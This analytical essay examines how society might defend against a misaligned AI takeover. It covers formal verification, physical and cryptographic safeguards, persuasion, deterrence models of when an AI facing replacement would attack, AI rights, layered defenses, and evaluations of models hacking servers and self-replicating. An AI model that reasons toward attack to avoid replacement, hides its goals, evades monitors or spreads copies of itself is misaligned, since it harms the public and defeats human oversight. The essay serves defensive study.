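Much of the optimism about software comes from formal verification. A programmer first writes an exact rule for what a program must never do, such as showing a file to someone without permission. The programmer or an AI then proves mathematically that the code obeys this rule for every possible input, and another program checks the proof. Ordinary testing might try a million inputs and miss the one that an attacker finds. If the proof is correct, no input can make the program break the rule, so no attacker can find one, however intelligent.

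An attacker can still look for something the proof leaves out. The programmer may have stated the wrong rule, the chip may not behave as the proof assumes, or an employee may give away the password. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a machine-checked proof is highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that human experts often have to check the formulation.

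Buterin expects defense to win in the end because developers can look for flaws before they release their software. If only attackers have a superhuman bug finder, they will find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can run it first and leave attackers little to find.

His evidence is weaker than his argument. He shows that bugs per thousand lines of code are falling, but the trend comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, and it assumes top-quality security techniques. Most of the world's code is written without them. He also accepts that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

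He expects some bugs to survive because people have not worked out exactly what they want a program to do, and others to remain in unimportant software, where companies prefer new features to greater security. He argues that neither problem need affect the systems that keep people alive. He would hold the hardware in those systems to the same standard, with factories designed so that outsiders can verify what the chips do.

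Buterin also answers the objection that this is impossible. *AI 2027* assumes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they could not write code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a good argument that such code is technically possible, but a weaker one that people will install it. The copies in the scenario also belong to the misaligned AI, which might sabotage the work.

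So far in 2026, AI has found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers have repaired them, which supports the first half of his argument better than the second. Defenders may well win once developers check everything before release, but a misaligned AI could attack before then.

### Resting security on physics and mathematics

Another way to withstand a very intelligent attacker is to rely on limits that intelligence cannot change. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater proposed this in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, a 2025 report for RAND, an American research organization. They present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and they don't claim that perfect defense is possible. The report treats a superintelligent AI as an extreme case of the ordinary problem in security engineering. The engineer states what the attacker can do, then builds protections from parts that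 would hold even so. These parts would rest on three kinds of limits: how much computation a problem takes, how much information a message contains, and what anyone can do to the physical world.

In their example, two people called Alice and Bob send messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add protections:

1. They take their secret keys off any connected computer, so that AIvan cannot copy them over a network.
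2. They put their equipment inside metal shielding, so that no stray signals leak out.
3. They switch to post-quantum cryptography, which its designers intend to withstand quantum computers.
4. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which they use once and then destroy.

With the one-time pad, unlike the other protections, an attacker can't find the message by guessing keys, however much intelligence or computing power it has. If AIvan tries every possible key, it gets every possible message of that length and can't tell which is the real one. The drawback is that Alice and Bob must safely exchange keys beforehand, and the keys must be as long as all the messages they will ever send. This is practical for two spies but not for a shop with a million customers.

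Each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy and raises the chance that somebody notices it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on the same idea and adds more physical examples, such as hardware that prevents an autonomous machine from operating without cryptographic authorization, and power stations that people can shut down by hand. The aim is to make regaining control possible, even if extremely costly, in situations where it would otherwise be impossible.

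*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticizes the RAND report for overrating its safeguards. It points out that human attackers got the Stuxnet worm into Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. It also objects that engineers would have to evaluate each safeguard repeatedly, which could take years, and AI capabilities might rise too quickly to allow that. The Stuxnet example is a fair warning about safeguards described as physical limits. Keeping equipment off the internet only works if nobody breaks the rule by plugging in a memory stick, whereas the secrecy of the one-time pad is mathematically proven.

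In the Alice and Bob example, as in Buterin's three routes to takeover, the AI attacks from outside the system being defended. If Alice drafts her messages with an AI on her laptop, that AI reads them before they are encrypted.

### How AI's discoveries in cryptography bear on this

Cryptography is a good test of both Buterin's optimism and the RAND proposal, because for decades it has been the field where security rests most directly on mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years at NIST, the US standards agency. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000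 in usage costs. The researcher working with the model knew theoretical computer science but was no expert on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures that HAWK relies on.

Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, and the model found such a symmetry. This halved HAWK's key strength, which cuts the work of breaking a key by far more than half because that work grows exponentially with key strength. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

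The full-size version of HAWK was still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would have restored its security. But HAWK was attractive because it was efficient, and larger keys would have removed much of that efficiency. The Hacker News reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

Green thought it significant that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. So some of HAWK's apparent strength came from a shortage of experts with time to examine it. A defense that depends on that shortage works against human attackers of every kind but fails against an AI that can do the analysis those experts had no time for.

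Other cryptography held up better. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data when both sides share a secret key. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only when AES runs 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. Even then, it can't be carried out in practice, because the victim would first have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

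Green attributes the difference to mathematical structure. The designers of a shared-key cipher can make the scrambling as messy as they like. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, needs a tidy mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction but hard to reverse without a secret. Attackers can look for ways to exploit the structure that makes such a problem useful. People have found only a handful of these problems and can't be certain that no good attacks remain undiscovered.

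In November, Anthropic published later results on the post-quantum standards that NIST has already adopted. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, examines these results. At present key sizes, the new attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far from practical. The attack matters more in the long run, because it means that enlarging the keys would add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed. The results also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

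The most serious news came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected, but they did not specify which systems were. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of older public-key cryptography, was affected.

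These discoveries weaken the parts of the RAND proposal that depend on problems believed but not proven to be hard. They don't affect the one-time pad or physical switches. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's use of multiple layers also seems wise, since an attacker who solved one mathematical problem would still face the others. CIRG similarly recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace any one of them. The US National Security Agency's December advisory also recommended making schemes quick to replace, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

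The evidence for Buterin's view is mixed. HAWK is almost a model case, since AI found the weakness before anyone depended on the scheme. Cryptography already in use is harder to fix. The US government has given its agencies until 2030 to finish replacing theirs, although Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to do so by mid-2027. Replacement also can't protect data that adversaries have already copied, and the National Security Agency warns that they are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can.

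It also mattered who made the discovery. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them. A misaligned AI that found them first might not have told anyone.

### Persuasion: the weakest of the three

A filter or a proof works without anyone judging what an attacker wants. Defenses against persuasion mostly lack this advantage, because the attack may look exactly like good advice. Buterin worries that an AI could convince people that they don't need defenses against it and that anyone who builds them is a criminal.

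Buterin proposes two remedies for manipulation. If public discussion takes place on many separate platforms, no manipulator can reach everyone through just one. Each person should also have an AI on their own device that acts in their interest and warns them about manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Later tools could check links, rumors and cryptocurrency addresses. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that is only slightly less intelligent. Getting such tools to everyone would be very difficult, so Buterin would settle for reaching politicians, civil servants and programmers in important positions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

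Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued that the attacker has the advantage in manipulation. Training an AI to manipulate people is fairly easy because success can be measured by whether the target accepts the intended belief. An AI that protects people has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest argument, and nobody has a clear test for that. People could cut themselves off from all outside contact, but they would lose the discussions through which they correct their mistakes.

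Dai's argument weakens the case for some of Buterin's tools more than others. A link checker has as clear a goal as the fraudster, because a link either leads to the bank's real website or doesn't. There is no such check for a minister who hears that an AI with an excellent record should run the country's cyber defenses, and the AI might not have to lie about its record.

Kokotajlo raised the more basic problem that in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. Buterin's remedy therefore assumes that developers have solved at least part of the alignment problem, perhaps for weaker models. That assumption could hold, since a model can check rumors without being superintelligent. But the closer the assistant's abilities must be to the persuader's, the harder it is to be sure the assistant is loyal.

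In the same online discussion, in July 2025, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked them where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis (the delusions that some users develop in long conversations with chatbots), and why nobody had built it beforehand.

The lack of such a tool suggests that defenses do not appear just because technology permits them. This is a reasonable test because the problem did not require superintelligence, and the companies best placed to build the tool already had capable models. Still, one missing tool does not prove that defensive persuasion is impossible. The companies can instead retrain their chatbots to stop encouraging delusions, but a developer could not retrain a misaligned AI it did not control.

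Some protections don't require anyone to judge arguments. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve a dangerous action, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it. They add that persuasion is an uncertain method for the AI, since anyone who refuses may also raise the alarm. Suppose three people must approve an action and each decides independently. An AI that can persuade one person in ten would succeed one time in a thousand. An AI that can persuade nine in ten would succeed 73 percent of the time, so the rule would provide little protection. The three decisions may also not be independent, particularly if everyone asks the same AI for advice.

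## Can an AI be deterred by identification and punishment?

Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm to whoever makes the attempt and so can deter even someone with a good chance of success. Requiring three people to approve a dangerous action is deterrence by denial, while a prison sentence is deterrence by punishment. Snyder was writing about the Cold War. Troops who could halt a Soviet invasion of Western Europe deterred by denial, because they lowered the Soviet Union's chance of gaining territory. Nuclear missiles aimed at Soviet cities would not have stopped the invasion, but they deterred by punishment because the Soviet Union risked retaliation if it invaded.

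Denial works even if nobody knows who the attacker is. For punishment to work, the defenders must be able to find the attacker and take away something it values, and the attacker must believe that they will. An AI outside human control may be hard to threaten. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that once such an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect.

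### Defenses that need a culprit

Several familiar defenses depend on an identifiable attacker with something to lose:

- Criminal law needs a defendant whom a court can imprison or fine. It can still reach an AI's human helpers. An AI that needs somebody to collect a package must find a person willing to risk prison, or deceive one who doesn't know what is inside.
- Sanctions freeze the money and trade of a named person, company or state. An AI could keep its money in other people's names. If investigators found the accounts, freezing them would still hurt, but mainly by taking away the means to attack, which is denial.
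- Retaliation needs an address. An AI might run on rented computers in a country whose government knows nothing about it. It might also make the attack look like another state's work, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong country.
- Customer checks at banks, cloud companies and laboratory suppliers assume that a customer's identity reveals something about the danger, which it doesn't if an AI has taken over the account.

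The screening of DNA orders depends partly on identifying the customer. Suppliers can check who is ordering, and they can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. Only the sequence comparison works on every customer, but suppliers can't rely on it alone, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses and refusing every match would stop their work. A supplier may therefore refuse a matching order from a stranger but fill one from a trusted laboratory, even if an AI has taken over the laboratory's account. Suppliers could narrow this gap by refusing a few of the worst sequences to everyone, or by asking a scientist in person whether the laboratory placed the order.

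### A simple model of the decision to attack

Suppose an AI compares attacking with carrying on as before. Let p be its chance of success, V the value to the AI of winning, L the value of failing, and S the value of not attacking. It attacks if

p·V + (1 − p)·L > S

which is the same as saying that p must exceed (S − L)/(V − L). If winning is worth 100, failing is worth 0 and not attacking is worth 50, the AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 0.5. An AI whose developer is about to replace it has much less to lose. If not attacking is worth only 2, it attacks at any chance above 0.02.

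The table adds an AI that already holds a powerful position, and a punishment the AI cares about as much as winning.

| The AI's prospects if it doesn't attack | Attacks above this p if failure is worth 0 | Attacks above this p if punishment makes failure worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Already powerful (S = 90) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Fairly good (S = 50) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| About to lose its place to a new model (S = 2) | 0.02 | 0.51 |

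In theory, punishment helps most with the AI that has least to lose, but it is hard to find a punishment that such an AI would mind. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law offers none. Companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will, so a capable misaligned AI already expects humans to shut it down. Threatening to shut it down if it misbehaves adds almost no deterrence, just as a further sentence adds little for a prisoner who already faces execution.

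To move L below zero, a punishment would have to set back the AI's goals further than failure alone does. If an AI wanted as many factories as possible, people could threaten to demolish the ones it had built. But they would have to know what it wanted, and a misaligned AI often has reason to hide that.

Defenders would also have to catch the AI. If a suitable punishment exists but they identify only one failed attacker in five, the expected value of failing is −20 instead of −100. The threshold then drops from 0.75 to 0.58 for the AI with S = 50, and from 0.51 to 0.18 for the AI with S = 2.

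### Does the risk of failure restrain an AI?

The model supports Buterin's argument that an AI in a powerful position would not risk that position by releasing a plague that might only partly work. If S is 90, the AI needs a better than 90 percent chance of success to attack, so defenses that would defeat one attack in eight would deter it.

However, partial failure may have some value to the AI. Suppose a plague only half works, and the AI is left at war with the survivors but controls data centers worth 40 to it. The powerful AI still needs about a 0.83 chance of full success to attack. But the AI with S = 50 now attacks if its chance is above 0.17, instead of 0.5, and the one with S = 2 attacks whatever its chance. Deterrence depends on how bad partial failure would be for the AI, while air filters and vaccines mostly limit the harm to people.

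Gruetzemacher similarly argued in May 2026 that hardened infrastructure and credible plans to cut off the networks or power an AI depends on would discourage a takeover by making it harder to plan. He says this works only if the AI expects leaders to carry out those plans, even though a shutdown would also harm people who need the same networks and power. Food reserves could therefore help deter an AI by making leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

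This effect could be large. Suppose a shutdown would defeat 90 percent of attacks, nothing else would stop them, and leaders would order a shutdown only half the time. An attack would then have a 55 percent chance of success, which is high enough for the AI with S = 50 to attack. If better reserves meant that leaders would order a shutdown 80 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 28 percent and that AI would not attack.

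Neither version does much to deter an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that such a model may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning, instead of waiting until it is sure. Gruetzemacher also thinks that systems facing replacement may take significant risks. Software companies routinely retire old versions, so a misaligned model can normally expect to be replaced. To deter a model with S = 2 by denial alone, defenders would have to keep its chance of success below 2 percent.

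A model that attacks with a 3 percent chance of success will usually fail, and its failure would warn everyone. But if one model after another attacked and people didn't improve their defenses, the chance that at least one had succeeded would pass 50 percent at the 23rd attempt.

An AI that plans far ahead may also be hard to deter. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a misaligned agent weighs what it would lose by confronting humans against the risk that they will shut it down if it doesn't. The more it values the distant future, the more it gains by removing that risk, so sufficiently far-sighted agents choose confrontation. This conclusion is less secure if confrontation may fail, because a far-sighted agent could then lose that future by confronting humans.

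### What if the AI misjudges its chances?

The model uses the true chance of success, but an attacker acts on its own estimate. NSI (2024) reviews research on how people respond to punishment and reports that the perceived risk of getting caught influences behavior most, and often differs greatly from the actual risk. An AI could also be wrong about its chances, particularly if it has never tried anything similar.

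If an AI overestimates its chance of success, it may attack and fail. Denial has then failed as deterrence but still works as defense, because the filters and locks stop the attack. If the threat of punishment fails to deter an attack, punishing the attacker afterwards won't undo the damage, although it might discourage the next one.

Defenders could try to correct an overconfident AI by publicizing what they have built. This is fairly safe for an air filter, which works just as well against an attacker who understands it, but riskier for a monitoring system with gaps. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that developers already train AI on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behavior, and on public discussions of how to counter it. Telling an AI about such a defense might lower its estimate of p while raising p itself.

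Some systems may not weigh outcomes like this. An AI that breaks into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish a task may never consider the consequences of being caught, and a threat it doesn't consider can't deter it. Gruetzemacher therefore limits his claim about deterrence to AI that intentionally undermines human control. An AI that doesn't weigh outcomes could also be safer than the model predicts, for example if training gave it an aversion to harming people that held even when an attack looked likely to succeed.

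### Could rights give an AI something to lose?

Another way to discourage an attack is to raise S, by making peace more attractive to the AI. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The AI's payoffs are as follows, and the humans' are the mirror image:

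| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | 0 | 3,000 |

The AI and humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each in peace.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a simple right against deletion would reliably solve this. The right makes the AI better off only by making humans worse off, so the AI will suspect that humans plan to withdraw it later. It also works only for some payoffs. For example, if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AI enough to keep it peaceful without making themselves worse off than if they left it alone.

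Contracts are different because both parties gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 deals are worth slightly more than the 5,000 a side would gain from a surprise attack. An attack would end the trade, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace. Mutual attack remains possible, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would signal peaceful intentions.

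The argument assumes that the AI expects trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out any discount for the future and say that including one would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that isn't always true. If each deal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the AI can expect about 1,000 deals, worth 3,000 in total, and the surprise attack looks better again. They acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative, but trade is unlikely to restrain an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month.

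Giving AIs property rights would make it possible to punish them, because a court could fine them in proportion to the offense. Salib and Goldstein would make these rights conditional on duties. For example, the law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own capabilities without human oversight.

Wealth might still make an AI more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its rights to grow until it neither needed humans nor feared them. They reply that without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain, so at worst the rights delay it. But this conclusion depends on the payoffs in their game. An AI with S = 2 and a 1 percent chance of winning would not attack. If rights raised S to 50 but its lawful earnings raised its chance of winning to 60 percent, it would attack. Salib and Goldstein recognize that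 a later conflict could be worse for humans than an early one, which is why the duties matter so much to their proposal.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises waiting before deciding on AI rights. It warns that AI systems with rights could multiply exponentially and soon outnumber humans, and that the consequences could be irreversible.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that an AI have inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computers it needs to exist. It argues that an AI with this security would find a violent takeover inefficient. These rights would raise S, but if the AI kept its property after a failed attack, they would raise L too. With S = 50 and L = 40, the AI attacks if its chance of success exceeds 0.17, compared with 0.5 when failure costs it everything. For the AI to be deterred, some of these rights would have to lapse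 after an attack, much as a person's right to liberty is limited by a prison sentence.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could still switch off an AI that has rights. The law already balances human rights against one another when they conflict, so it could also permit the shutdown of a dangerous AI under due process. This is promising as deterrence, because an AI that behaves well would have little to fear from the switch. Due process takes time, however, so the law would probably have to allow an emergency shutdown before a hearing, as it allows the police to arrest someone before a trial.

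Salib and Goldstein point out that even a switch that only might work would still make attacking risky. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. In the model, this lowers V, the value of winning. If V is 60 instead of 100, the AI with S = 50 needs a chance of winning above 0.83 to justify attacking, but the one with S = 2 still needs only about 0.03.

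Rights therefore look most useful with an AI that expects to be around for a long time and would find a fight risky. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity easily and had nothing to gain from trade.

### Threats between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to dominate the others by building a superintelligent AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. The strategy suggests tracking, among other measures, the number of serious, undisclosed software flaws that could disable a major AI project. MAIM assumes that governments are rational enough to respond to threats of sabotage. For terrorists and other rogue actors, the strategy relies on limiting what they can do.

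MAIM therefore affects a misaligned AI only through its developer. A government that fears sabotage might develop AI more slowly, and sabotage might stop a project before it produced a dangerous system. Legal liability might likewise make AI companies more careful. Once an AI has escaped its developer's control, punishing the developer does not restrain the AI.

Even between states, the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile. Leaving aside the cost of launching the strike, if it would succeed half the time, victory must be worth at least as much as the attacker would lose in a failed strike. If it would succeed one time in ten, victory must be worth at least nine times that loss. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

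In the paper's model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, states do not become more cautious when the potential disaster is worse. A disaster caused by a misaligned AI would hit the state that waited as well as the one that went ahead, so fear of it gives neither a reason to hold back. The state that loses the race also has no way to retaliate. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to provide the missing threat by having rivals strike before anyone wins, which requires them to notice in time that a state is close to winning.

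*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such arrangement to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. It also considers whether MAIM might make misaligned AI more likely, since states threatening one another would want AI systems that strongly favored their own side and could act against large numbers of people. It adds that states would train their systems to favor themselves anyway, so the extra danger is unclear.

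The threat of sabotage could also directly make a misaligned AI more willing to attack. If the AI expected a rival state to wreck its data center, it would have less to lose by attacking and would accept a lower chance of success.

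## What changes when the attacker adapts, copies itself and gathers resources?

An AI with little to lose might attack even at poor odds, and it could improve those odds by looking for the weakest point. Suppose there are ten routes to takeover, and defenders have cut the chance of success to 1 percent on nine of them, but it is still 30 percent on the tenth. An attacker that chose a route at random would succeed about 4 percent of the time, while one that found the weak route would succeed 30 percent of the time. Further spending on the nine strong routes would not lower the chance of success on the tenth.

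Finding the weak route takes work. If an AI can copy itself, many copies can search at once, and if it can also get money and computers, it can keep searching after its first attempts fail.

### Byrnes's argument

Supporters of defensive technology often expect well-behaved AI systems to do much of the defending. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that even powerful, good AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios. He gave four reasons:

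1. Attack and defense are not evenly matched.
2. Humans may not trust the good AGIs.
3. The good AGIs may not have enough resources.
4. The defenders need to prevent bad AGIs from arising in the first place.

Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, although the programs for hardening the world consist largely of such measures. He thought the only feasible solutions might be extreme: forcefully preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction, or building a massive defense against all AGIs after one of them had caused a catastrophe. He considered all of these unlikely, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

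The need for prevention is perhaps the least obvious of his premises. An AI that guards a house can lock the doors and check visitors, but an attacker might cut off the electricity or destroy the computer the AI runs on. To rule that out, the AI would have to watch, and perhaps control, much of the neighborhood. Few people would want to give it that much power, so the need for prevention makes the lack of trust a bigger problem.

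This is a good argument against defenses that fight an attack only after it begins. It has less force against an air filter or a correct proof about a piece of software, which don't have to defeat the attacker to work. It also depends on how many good AGIs exist when the first bad one appears, and how far ahead they are. With a large enough lead, the defenders might win even where attack is somewhat easier than defense.

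### When is one success enough?

The single domain theorem generalizes the worry about weak points. If an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and winning there is enough for takeover, then the defense fails, however strong it is elsewhere. This is true almost by definition, but it leaves open how many domains would each be enough for takeover.

Small chances add up quickly when an attacker has several routes. If it has ten independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 40 percent. This result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the same weakness would open all ten, the total could be as low as 5 percent, and if at most one route could work, it would be 50 percent.

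But a takeover may also require several successes in a row, which favors the defender. An AI that released a plague would still need electricity, working data centers and some way to repair them once the technicians were ill. If its plan has five steps and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole plan works only 33 percent of the time. The defender's advantage shrinks as the attacker improves. At 95 percent per step, the same plan works 77 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement about the theorem is about whether an attacker could take over by succeeding at any one of many attempts or would have to complete every step in a sequence.

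Defenders can put several layers of protection on each route of attack. If three layers each stop 80 percent of attacks and fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of attacks get through. But suppose the layers share a flaw, perhaps because they all rely on the same AI model, and the flaw disables all three in 10 percent of cases. The share that gets through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7 percent. Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would reduce this only to 10.1 percent, while halving how often the flaw disables the layers would reduce it to 5.8 percent.

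An attacker that tried ten independent routes protected this way would have about an 8 percent chance of getting through at least one if the layers on each route shared no flaw, and about a 68 percent chance if they did. Even the 68 percent may be too low, because the 10 percent assumes the attacker runs into the flaw by luck, and an adaptive attacker would look for it.

### Do repeated attempts give the attacker away?

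The 40 percent figure assumes that the attacker can try all ten routes, even if earlier attempts fail. In practice, a failed attempt may alert defenders. Suppose the attacker tries one route at a time, and each failure carries a 20 percent chance that defenders catch it and shut it down for good. Its chance of success then falls from 40 to about 19 percent. If the chance of being caught after each failure is 50 percent, it succeeds less than 10 percent of the time.

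Defenders don't need to block every route completely, because a route that works one time in twenty but usually raises the alarm is a poor choice for an AI that must stay hidden. This is part of the reasoning behind RAND's layered safeguards.

Copying can take this advantage away. If ten copies try the ten routes at the same moment, catching one afterwards doesn't stop the others, and the chance that at least one succeeds is back at 40 percent. But defenders could learn a lot about the rest from one captured copy, since they probably share its weights and habits. Whether copying helps the attacker on balance may depend on how quickly defenders can use one discovery to search everyone's computers.

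### The law binds only one side

A rogue AI can spread to any server it manages to break into, pay people with stolen money and lie about who is hiring them. An AI that defends against it would normally act for a company or a government, which has to obey the law and may be liable if its AI does not. How much the defending AI may do depends on whom it works for:

- A security company's AI can protect its clients' computers but may have few legal options outside them.
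- A police AI would have wider powers, but only in its own country and only once somebody had broken the law.
- A military or intelligence AI could act abroad, at the risk that another government would treat this as an act of war.

Suppose a rogue AI has copied itself onto household devices in forty countries. A security company that discovers the copies can't simply break into the devices to delete them, even though the AI broke in without permission. An AI that gains power through persuasion or ordinary business is even harder to stop, since it may break no law. Its owner may also refuse to switch it off because they think it is harmless or want it to succeed.

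Defenders have lawful access to money, staff, public credibility, open channels of communication and help from the authorities, all of which a rogue AI has to steal or do without. A software company can send a security fix to all its customers, and a cloud company can close an account. These large advantages probably matter more than the AI's freedom to break the law if the AI is small or clumsy, but they matter less if the attack is over before anyone can get a court order.

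Governments could give defending AIs wider powers in advance, but those powers would be dangerous if a defending AI were itself misaligned. Legislators also may not grant them until people take the threat seriously. Byrnes's premise about trust applies here too, because people who distrust a defending AI will probably want tighter rules for it.

### Can AI systems already copy themselves and get what they need?

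Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of tasks that self-replication would require, such as buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

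Copying improved quickly after that. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI on it. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
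| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a freely downloadable model called Qwen. GPT-5.4 declined 46 of its 82 runs, which lowered its success rate from 33 percent of the runs it attempted to about 15 percent of all runs. Some Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, matched GPT-5.4's 33 percent. After a single prompt, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

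The results also show that a long chain of steps may not protect anyone for long. Opus 4.5 broke into the server in every run it didn't refuse, but it rarely got the copy working. Opus 4.6, released three months later, broke in about as often and usually did get the copy working.

The servers in this test were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no intrusion detection, and the researchers gave the models its address. A model acting on its own would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough graphics chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. Only a small fraction of internet servers have such chips.

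A replicator that could run on cheaper hardware would not face this shortage. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated in October that small models may be only months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, and stronger models could do the whole sequence. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will be able to do the same by the end of 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the tests left out some security steps, so spreading across real devices would be harder.

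Such a replicator would have no central computer for defenders to switch off, but it might need days to double its numbers. Suppose it starts as one copy, doubles every two days and goes unnoticed for ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. By then there are 32 copies. After that the arithmetic resembles an epidemic's, and the number of copies falls only if defenders remove more than half of them in each doubling period. If they remove 90 percent every two days, 32 copies shrink to about one in four days. If they remove 40 percent, the number still grows by a fifth every two days.

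Defenders need to eliminate every copy of the AI, because a single remaining copy could start again. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people relax their emergency measures. He therefore treats stopping the spread and eliminating the AI as separate tasks, and wants defenders to complete both before they restore normal service.

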